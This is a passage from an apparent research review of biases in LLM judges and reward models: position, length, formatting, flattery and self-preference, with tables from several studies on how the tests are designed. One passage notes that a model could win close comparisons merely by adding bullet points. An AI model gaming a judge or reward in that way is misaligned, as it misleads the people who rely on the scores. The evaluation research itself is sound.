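It is also unclear how much of the gain came from debiasing. According to the paper's appendix, the preferred judgements in that stage came from a stronger model, so FairJudge may have improved partly by imitating a better judge. The formula for the final stage rewards verdicts that match reference scores, so it trains for correctness, although the main text presents it as a reward for consistency.

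Zhou and colleagues measured this more directly. For most of the biases in their training data, they had GPT-4o write wrong answers with an attractive surface feature, such as confident wording or neat formatting. For others, such as position, they changed the order or the context. They then trained judges to prefer the correct answer. Their main measure, bias sensitivity, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when a misleading cue is introduced. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 26.9% before training, 20.7% after ordinary training without these examples, and 10.8% after training with them.

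Training the judge for correctness alone reduced its overall sensitivity to the cues from 26.9% to 20.7%. This is evidence against a general tendency to swap one shortcut for another, which might have left the total unchanged.

The further drop to 10.8% is harder to interpret, because the measure counts only changes from correct to wrong. Changes in the other direction matter too, since a cue that should be irrelevant has still changed the verdict. Zhou and colleagues published both counts for the untrained judge, and the approximate figures for the trained ones follow from their accuracy and sensitivity. All figures are percentages of all pairs:

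| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.8 | 61.4 | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Ordinary training | 73.1 | 64.9 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Training against biases | 72.1 | 77.4 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

After training against biases, the judge switched verdicts in response to misleading cues almost as often as after ordinary training. The training mainly affected the direction of the switches, so that adding a misleading cue now made the judge more accurate. If the judge had learned to ignore the cues, it would be about equally accurate with and without them.

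The judge may have learned to count attractive features, such as confidence or good formatting, against an answer. The special training examples put the attractive feature on a wrong answer, and most cues in the test also favour the worse answer, so a judge that did this would score well in both. It would also be biased against good answers that have these features.

Another explanation is that the rewritten test pairs may have been easier than the originals, because Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which a strong model still agreed with the human label. That probably isn't the full explanation, because all 18 judges they tested before this training were less accurate with the cues. Putting the cues on the better answer instead would show whether the trained judge is biased against them.

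Zhou and colleagues tested the trained judges only on the kinds of bias they had trained against, so the results also can't show whether other biases grew. They reported only a combined rate for the biases they tested, so decreases in some could hide an increase in another.

General accuracy gives some indication of side effects. On JudgeBench, the judge trained against biases scored 49.7%, about 13 pairs fewer than the 53.4% after ordinary training. On RewardBench, it scored 79.7%, compared with 80.4% after ordinary training. Its training used one special example for every four ordinary ones. When Zhou and colleagues used equal numbers of each, bias sensitivity was no better, at 11.9%, but the RewardBench score fell to 75.2%. The score on RMB, another general benchmark, was 53.2%, compared with 61.6% after ordinary training. They suggest that too many special examples dilute the signal about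 quality and make the judge overfit to the biased features.

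## How can length and style be tested without changing quality?

To test a judge for length or style bias, researchers change one feature of an answer and check whether the verdict changes. That change may also affect the answer's quality, so the test needs more controls than an order swap does.

Unlike swapping the order of two answers, lengthening one changes its text. If the judge then prefers the longer answer, it may favor length, or the added sentences may have made the answer clearer. The editor may also have changed something else, such as a spelling mistake, and some verdicts would have changed even without an edit.

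### The steps of a valid test

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of a candidate and aims to leave its quality as it was. The reversal rate is the share of verdicts that change after the edit. A test that separates length from the other explanations could run as follows:

1. Edit the length of one candidate. The editor is usually another language model, with instructions to leave everything else alone.
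2. Edit in both directions, lengthening short answers and shortening long ones, because a judge may react to one and not the other.
3. Check the quality of the result. Either use questions with a known answer, so that no edit can change which candidate is right, or have people compare the versions without knowing which one is the original.
4. Have the same editor rewrite the same candidate at its original length. This control rewrite shows how the judge responds to rewriting as such.
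5. Run every version in both orders and average, so that position bias can't pass for a preference about length.
6. Run the judge again on the unedited pairs, to find out how many verdicts change by chance.

An edit may also fail to change the intended feature, so the change is worth measuring. Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers, but 16 of the expansions were shorter than the originals. The corrected scores, based on actual length, show that three of the five judges preferred longer answers. One of the paper's summary claims is still that all five preferred shorter ones, apparently left over from an analysis based on the position in which answers were shown.

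### Why one rewrite is not enough

The control rewrite is similar to a method for reward models, which score one answer at a time. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a single attribute of an answer, such as its length, affects the score. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset might not isolate the effect of length, because long answers may differ from short ones in many other ways. Rewriting each answer to change its length reduces these differences but introduces another, because language models tidy up text whenever they rewrite it.

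Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an attribute that should not matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one so that it started with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although nobody had asked it to. The scores for one review, with typos in 30% of its words, were:

| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Typos? | Score |
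|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because neither has typos. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

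Let f be the effect of the attribute and e the combined effect of everything else that rewriting changes. A single rewrite measures f + e. With two rewrites, both versions contain e, so subtracting one score from the other leaves f. Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average if e does not depend on the direction of the rewrite and the two effects add.

The first condition seems doubtful for length. A model that lengthens an answer may add a useful example. When it shortens the answer again, it may cut that example, or keep it and cut something else. Either way, the two rewrites differ in content as well as length. RATE also measures only how the score responds to an attribute, so it can't distinguish a bias from a fair reward for a better answer.

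Even so, RATE found much smaller length effects than the simple comparison did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. The model had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity, which would be bias substitution.

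Adding an attribute can also have a substantially different effect from removing it, which is why edits are made in both directions. Rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers have 200 pairs and toss a coin to choose one candidate in each. They collect a verdict on the original pair, on the same pair again, on a version with a control rewrite of the chosen candidate, and on a version with the chosen candidate lengthened. Every verdict averages both orders. The numbers are invented:

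| Compared with the first verdict | Verdicts that changed | Towards the chosen candidate | Away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeat | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Control rewrite | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| Lengthened | 52 | 41 | 11 |

Lengthening reversed the verdict in 52 of the 200 pairs (26%). The control rewrite also changed 22 verdicts, 10 of which would be expected from chance alone. Subtracting all 22 leaves 30 reversals, or 15% of pairs, that can be attributed to length. The subtraction is approximate because chance and length can affect the same pair, and with 200 pairs the estimate is uncertain by about seven points either way.

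The direction of the changes gives a second estimate. Lengthening moved a net 30 verdicts towards the longer version, and the control rewrite moved a net 2 towards the rewritten one, so length accounts for a net 28 verdicts, or 14% of pairs. Here the two estimates nearly agree. If the 52 reversals had split evenly between the two directions, the judge would still be sensitive to length but would not favour long answers overall.

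The coin toss matters for this second estimate because lengthening only losing candidates would have made every reversal favour the longer answer, including reversals due to chance.

### Five judges and two kinds of edit

Soumik tested five judges on pairs in which both answers had the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. In the style test, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other was plain prose. In the length test, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other on average, and the extra text was meant to be filler. Each score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, and runs from −1 to +1.

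| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer | The same, with a longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges, and Soumik concludes that style bias is far larger. This comparison understates the effect of order, because the position score is a net figure for pairs of identical answers. When Soumik ran GPT-4o on MT-Bench in both orders and turned conflicting verdicts into ties, the share of ties rose from 4% to 21%, so order was still changing many of its verdicts.

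The style scores are more robust because Soumik ran each style pair in both orders. Applying the tie rule to conflicting verdicts changed the scores by no more than 0.06, which is among the most direct evidence that correcting for order does little to reduce style bias. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped more, lowering Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60.

The style preference also varied by topic. On maths questions, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time, but on creative writing their scores were 0.00 and +0.25. GPT-4o's low overall score combines opposite preferences, +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the preference would be legitimate.

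With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 is compatible with no preference. The evidence that Claude differs from the judges scoring +0.40 or above is stronger than the evidence that it prefers brevity.

The last column of the table shows results from the rubric-and-reasoning prompt, run in both orders. This prompt made Claude's verdicts on MT-Bench more stable, but on these pairs it made four of the five judges favour the longer answer more strongly, and Claude's style score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. The change for any single judge could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to expect that a prompt that makes verdicts more stable will also reduce a judge's bias towards longer answers.

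Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer really was better. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o, which were roughly neutral about filler, can still detect a missing ending. It is only weak evidence that the other three can, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%.

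### Putting the attractive feature on the wrong answer

If a question has a known answer, quality doesn't have to be kept exactly constant, because neat formatting can't make a wrong answer correct. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses this design to test for formatting bias, giving the wrong answers typeset equations, step headings and structured labels while leaving the correct ones in plain text. In its test for authority bias, the wrong answers cite invented studies. In its test for confidence bias, the wrong answers are assertive while the correct ones hedge.

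This design tests whether style can outweigh a mistake. A judge could pass and still choose between two correct answers based on formatting. It could also pass by penalizing formatting, as the judge that Zhou and colleagues trained to resist biases may have learned to do.

Zhou and colleagues apply a similar design to human preferences in JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases:

- seven concern surface features of the answer: length, citations, formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail;
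- two concern the surrounding text: a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, and a phrase between the answers that makes the second look like a correction of the first;
- one concerns position;
- two concern identity: a statement of gender or race in front of the better answer.

For the surface features, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote both answers, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. Because both were rewritten, the effects of general polishing should partly cancel out, as in RATE. But the test also measures the combined effect of two edits, so its numbers will tend to be higher than those from editing one answer.

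Of the 500 length pairs, 291 passed the quality check, which required Gemini-2.5-Pro to agree with the original human label. The 209 failures are weak evidence that the edits often damaged the better answer, since the race test lost almost as many pairs (203 of 500) with an edit that only added a short statement to that answer. Gemini and the human annotators probably disagreed on many of the discarded pairs from the start.

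Bias sensitivity, the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong, varied widely. All figures are percentages:

| Judge | Position | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| Auto-J-13B | 15.5 | 73.8 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 |

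Auto-J, a model trained specifically as a judge, was less sensitive to position than Kimi-K2 but nearly six times as sensitive to length. Across the eleven judges given both tests, the two sensitivities correlate at about 0.5. Judges that are weak on one test are often weak on the other, but a good result on position is not enough to predict the result on length.

Bias sensitivity also counts verdicts that change by chance, so an unbiased judge that tossed a coin would score 50% on every test. The measure has no baseline from rerunning the judge without the cues, but counting changes from wrong to correct gives some idea of how much of it reflects the cues. Over all twelve tests, 1,149 of Auto-J's verdicts went from correct to wrong and 201 went from wrong to correct. For Claude-3.7-Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291. The cues therefore lowered Auto-J's accuracy by about 21 points and Claude's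 by about two.

Claude may still have reacted to some of the cues, since opposite reactions cancel out. But its overall sensitivity of 10.2% would be a poor estimate of how often a misleading cue can shift its judgment in the direction the cue suggests.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

These tests cover only features that researchers thought of in advance. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search for others. Their system starts with seven known biases and repeats the following cycle up to four times:

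1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of the known biases.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choice.
3. Where the judge chose wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more of what influenced it.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.
5. The teacher adds each proposed bias to the wrong answers in JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

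The search found between 14 and 48 biases per judge, with fewer in stronger models. These biases included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text word for word. On average, the edits raised error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 points.

The number of biases is probably too high. Any increase in errors, however small, counts as confirmation, so an edit with random effects would pass about half the time. The checks Lai and colleagues report also lack a control rewrite, so some of the increase may reflect a strong model's ability to make a wrong answer more persuasive.

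They used a separate model to check whether the edits had accidentally made wrong answers right. It classified the two candidates' final answers as the same in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the edited ones. That difference of about two points could explain part of the 6.9-point increase in errors, but not all of it.

They also tested whether the edits worked only by making answers longer. On RewardBench, they cut the edited answers back to about their original length:

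| Judge | Errors on original pairs | After the edits | After the edits, cut to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, because errors remained slightly above the original level. But cutting the answers removed around nine tenths of the increase, which is at least as strong evidence that length is the main cause. Cutting off the end of an answer also makes it worse, which helps the judge reject it, so the test probably underestimates the effect of the other features. Asking the teacher for an edited answer of the original length would have been better.

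Lai and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made 6,200 edited pairs and kept the 1,341 on which the judge Qwen3-32B gave the same wrong verdict in both orders. After human review, 1,178 remained. GPT-4o had an error rate of 74.7% on these pairs, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, the best of the five judges tested, had an error rate of 20.4%. Because the pairs were selected for being ones that one judge got wrong, these error rates don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use.

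*Auditing the Judge* starts from human verdicts instead. It looks for features that explain cases where people and judges disagree, then edits those features in cases where the two agree to measure how strongly each one sways the judge. This makes the list less likely to include preferences that people share with the judge.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives the main results of this work, which comes from Microsoft and Yonsei University. The researchers drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. The mean reversal rates for the five features they compared were:

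| Feature added to the answer | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list format | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The mean across all five features is about 16%. The article's summary gives it as 28.6%, which is the figure for lists alone. GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 39.4% of cases after a list rewrite and in 36.6% after a change in length.

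This result can be consistent with Soumik's tests, in which GPT-4o was nearly neutral about both markdown and length. Soumik's scores are net preferences, so opposite preferences cancel out, while a reversal rate counts every change. Soumik's style pairs also had the same content, whereas turning an answer into a *comprehensive* list may add points that the original lacked. We can't tell how much of the 39.4% is due to the list format without the reversal rates for control rewrites and plain repeats.

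Bias tests can be corrected for chance on a large scale. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran judges through twelve bias tests, including position, and counted only the changed verdicts beyond the number expected by chance. The average excess was 14.0 per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o. For the median of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 9.7. On this measure, the 2026 judges were not clearly better than GPT-4o, which was two years older.

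The number of biases a judge has depends on the threshold for counting one. Almost every test would show a statistically significant bias, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* counts a bias only if the excess reaches a minimum. The median 2026 judge is biased in six of the twelve tests with a minimum of 2 verdicts per 100, and in three with a minimum of 10. A count without such a minimum, like the one in BiasScope, is weak evidence of how much the biases matter.

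### What if people like lists too?

People often value structure and detail, so a judge that favours these qualities may be judging correctly. Telling a judge to ignore length altogether would make it worse at recognising thorough answers. The usual approach is to show people the same pairs of answers and count the judge's preference for length or style as bias only to the extent that it exceeds theirs.

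Soumik did this on a small scale with 30 of the style pairs and two annotators:

| | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 43% | +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | +94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | +80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | +66 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | +70 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | +13 |

Only GPT-4o resembles the annotators in the difference column, which accounts for ties. Llama's 73% is closer to the human figure than Claude's is, but Llama rated most of the remaining pairs as ties and almost never chose prose.

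The human figure is uncertain because one of the two annotators was Soumik and the margin of error is about 13 points. Even at 70%, people would choose markdown much less often than Gemini does. The annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance, so they had no shared preference on individual pairs for a judge to detect.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a larger scale. It used RATE's double rewrites to create 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The paper then tested four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet).

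They report two measures. Skew is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, which one can compare with how often people do. Miscalibration, in their sense, is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's on the same pair. The results differ greatly between features:

- On flattery, the LLM judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about 50%.
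- On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.
- On structure, the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs.

The models preferred lists in 89.5% of cases, and people therefore mostly shared this preference. If that rate applies to the reward models, people must have preferred the list in roughly three quarters of cases or more, because the number of times people and models chose the list can't differ by more than the number of pairs on which they disagreed. This is well above Soumik's 57%. Both figures may be right, since the questions, formatting and annotators all differed, but a human rate from one study can't serve as the baseline for another.

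Disagreement on individual pairs needs a baseline too. If people are split on a pair, even a perfect judge will often differ from the majority of three people. Across all five features, models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time, and some of that disagreement would remain even if the models had no bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the version with the exaggerated feature was worse. The average gap in skew between models and people halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but disagreement fell only to 32.5%.

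Comparing the judge with people in the worked example would also require people to judge the same 200 pairs before and after the edits. Suppose lengthening shifts a net 10 of their verdicts towards the longer answer, after subtracting the effect of the control rewrite. The judge's net shift was 28, which is 18 verdicts more than people's, or 9% of pairs. Whether people were right to prefer those 10 longer answers can only be checked against a known answer.

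Comparing rates can also mislead, because a judge that has learned people's preference correctly may still choose lists far more often than they do. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A judge that had to name a winner and knew nothing else about the answers would agree with people most often by choosing the list every time, a rate of 100%. Comparing the judge's stated probabilities with human rates, as the calibration standard does, avoids this problem.

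However, the exaggeration is harmful, whatever its cause, when a leaderboard or training reward uses only the winner. A model could win nearly every close comparison by adding bullet points, even though a third of readers would prefer the answer without them.

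## How can self-preference be told apart from good judgement?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of its model family, more than their quality warrants. It is the hardest of these biases to isolate, because a strong model often writes the better answer and ought to choose it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 judges on maths, general knowledge and coding. Models that solved more problems also tended to choose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, which would happen whether the judges were fair or biased.

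Researchers can edit an answer to make it shorter, but they can't edit it to change who wrote it. They can instead change the name attached to the answer, or hide the name and check whether the judge still prefers its own text. The first test measures how the judge responds to the name and the second how it responds to the writing, so a judge can pass one and fail the other.

### What a self-win rate of 65% means

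Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's. Exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and the judge picks its own 65% of the time. Whether that is fair depends on how often its own answers are the correct ones, and also on how often it makes ordinary mistakes. An impartial judge that errs on 20% of pairs, whoever wrote the answers, picks its own answer on 80% of the pairs where it is correct and 20% of the pairs where it is wrong. The fair self-win rates are then:

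| Judge's answer is correct | Fair rate for a judge that never errs | Fair rate for a judge that errs on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 65% | 59% |
| 75% | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% |

Picking its own answer 65% of the time is therefore fair for the flawless judge if its answers are correct on 65% of pairs, and for the error-prone judge if its answers are correct on 75%. If a judge's answers are correct on only half the pairs, either judge picks itself 15 percentage points too often, and if they are correct on 90%, either picks itself too rarely.

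Ordinary judging errors pull a model's self-win rate towards 50%. Comparing that rate directly with the model's true win rate therefore hides some of a strong model's self-preference and makes a weak model look biased when it is only inaccurate.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) compares models' win rates by their own verdicts with their win rates by the answer key on reading-comprehension questions. DeepSeek-V3 beat other models 73% of the time by its own verdicts and 66% by the answer key. Weaker models underestimated their own win rates.

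### Changing only the name

Changing the stated author of an answer tests how the judge responds to a name. The test is as well controlled as an order swap because the answer's text stays the same.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf and colleagues swapped the model names on blog posts. The label "Claude" raised scores whichever model had written the post, and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude rated its own posts 13 points higher under their true label, but this may not be self-preference, because Gemini also rated posts up to 21 points higher when they were labelled "Claude". Both judges may have been responding to the name's reputation.

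Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by using the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They also avoided differences in writing style by having ten models choose story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 elements, 30 times over, and then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

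The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average compared with the "other" label. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when they were and 4.91 when they weren't. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work.

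When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty ratings and lowered feasibility ratings. These changes may reflect the judges' expectations about proposals written by language models, rather than a general preference for their own work.

Labels can affect judges even when they are incidental. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) named different authors in the filenames of identical texts and found a small lasting preference for human authors over language models. Larger effects, which often depended on the particular text, partly hid this preference. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two summaries from the same model, one labelled "LLM" and the other "TradML". Depending on the judge, the labels moved 29% to 51% of the probability towards the verdict the labels favoured, and none away from it.

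If each answer is labelled with its author's name, the name moves with the answer when the order is swapped, so a judge that favours certain names can still pass the order-swap test. Removing the names fixes this, and many evaluations already do so. But a judge might still favour its own writing without them.

### Recognition or familiarity?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model could pick out its own text, the more it favoured that text.

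In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found significant self-preference in GPT-4, one of eight models they tested. They suggested a simpler explanation for it, that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they would have been likely to write themselves. A judge could then favour its own answers without recognising them, and it would also favour similar answers from other models.

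Neither a correlation with recognition nor one with perplexity rules out quality. The later studies control for quality in several ways:

| Test | What it holds steady | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with human scores | Quality as people see it | Tastes that people and the judge don't share |
| Use questions with known answers | Which answer is correct | Whether the judge could tell |
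| Substitute another model's wrong answer | The difficulty of the question | Whether one wrong answer is more convincing |
| Pair answers with equal scores | Quality as other judges score it | Other tastes that the judge's own answers satisfy |
| Reword the answers | The answer's main claim | Changes in clarity, and agreement with the claim |

### Comparing the judge with people

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human scores for 5,364 answers from nine models, had the same nine models score them, and fitted a regression. Leaving out a few terms, it is

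judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self bonus + family bonus

The self bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus applies only to answers from other models in its family. Each judge has its own leniency and sensitivity, so a judge that scores all answers generously doesn't appear to favour itself.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self bonuses, while Llama 3 8B had a negative one. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were 0.02 apart. The self bonus was about as large as that gap, so it could change their ranking.

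If the human scores are noisy, the regression corrects too little for quality, and a strong model's estimated self bonus includes part of its real advantage. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability in the human scores can inflate the result. They also assume that people and judges share any preference for length or style. Adding a control for length barely changed the estimates, so length is an unlikely explanation here.

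Without human scores, researchers can compare a judge with other judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical answers and found that all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. However, the order of the judges by self-preference depended on the measure. A judge's win rate for its own answers doesn't account for how other judges rated them, and raw scores depend on how strict each judge is, so the paper relies on ranks.

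Chae and colleagues' results without labels show how much such corrections matter. Seven of their ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After correction for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

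Those two judges could have distorted the average without favouring their own work. A model that gives all work similar scores appears to overrate its own work if other judges rate that work poorly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues address this by including a separate sensitivity term for each judge, but Chae and colleagues' model has no such term.

Although the average self-preference was near zero, some judges probably favoured their own selections and others disfavoured them. In a version of the analysis that let self-preference differ between judges, its standard deviation across them was 0.41 to 0.63 points. The near-zero average is also only weak evidence against the familiarity explanation, because the selections contained no sentences that the judges had written.

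### Questions with known answers

When a question has a known correct answer, we can check whether a judge was right to choose its own response. Chen and colleagues took pairs in which only one answer was correct and showed the judge each pair in both orders. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

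These figures are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the four pairs where it is wrong, or about 3.4, then it chooses its own answer about 99.4 times, and 96 of those choices (96.6%) are right. The 86% matters most for difficult problems, where the model's wrong answers occur.

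However, the 86% doesn't measure self-preference, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and might accept the same mistake from any source.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer on the other side stayed the same. Self-preference is then the excess:

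chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing the other model's wrong answer

The table below shows some of their results in per cent. The third column is calculated from the other two. For news summaries, "wrong" means that GPT-5 rated the summary worse.

| Judge | Task | Another model's wrong answer | Its own wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 34.1 | 54.1 | +20.0 |
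| Llama-3.1-70B | Maths | 30.4 | 28.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 42.1 | 65.4 | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Code | 14.8 | 15.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 70.0 | 47.2 | −22.8 |

On average, the substitution accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The GPT-4 row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, in which the judge favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own.

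The 89.6% is slightly inflated. It matches the average over 50 combinations of judge and task, some of which have reductions above 100% because the judge chose its own wrong answers less often than it chose the substitutes. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so most of the measured effect still disappears.

The control might also remove too much. If the substitute comes from a model related to the judge, the subtraction cancels any preference the judge has for its own model family, along with the effect of difficulty. Differences between the wrong answers could also distort the comparison, although Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes with the same wrong answer.

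Several large models still show a real excess. Qwen2.5-72B's excess on maths is based on only 20 wrong answers, but its excess on general knowledge is similar, at 19.3 points across 50 wrong answers.

The two papers differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and even less often when the reasoning was long. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the substitution, found no consistent benefit, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge find mistakes in anyone's answer, which would reduce how often it chooses its own wrong answers without changing the self-preference measured with the substitution.

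### Disguising the author

If judges favour text they recognise, disguising it should make them fairer. Mahbub and Feng had a different model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Each answer was a multiple-choice option with a short explanation, so the answer key still applied.

This small change made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. For example, Mistral-Small-24B picked the other model's correct answer 33.5% of the time after the change, up from 26.8%. Lower quality doesn't seem to explain this, because human raters saw no difference and the same edits had less effect on judges that had not written the answer.

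Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, although they had expected it to fall further, and the judges became better at telling which answer was theirs.

The proposed reason is that the judges still agreed with their own answers. A model that rates option C as correct will answer C and also prefer C as a judge, whoever wrote the explanation for it. Disguising the style cannot remove this agreement, and a judge that made no assessment of which answer is right would be useless.

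To compare the effects of style and belief, another test swapped the explanations, so that the competitor's correct option came with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose that option. This could be because they recognised their own style, or because their explanations were more convincing than the competitor's.

Mahbub and Feng kept only verdicts that were the same in both orders, so all the harmful self-preference they report comes from verdicts that passed an order-swap test.

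### Equal answers and stable verdicts

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also counted only stable choices. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored answers from 20 other models, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones. The self-preference score is the share of these pairs on which a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models.

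| Judge | Chose itself in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

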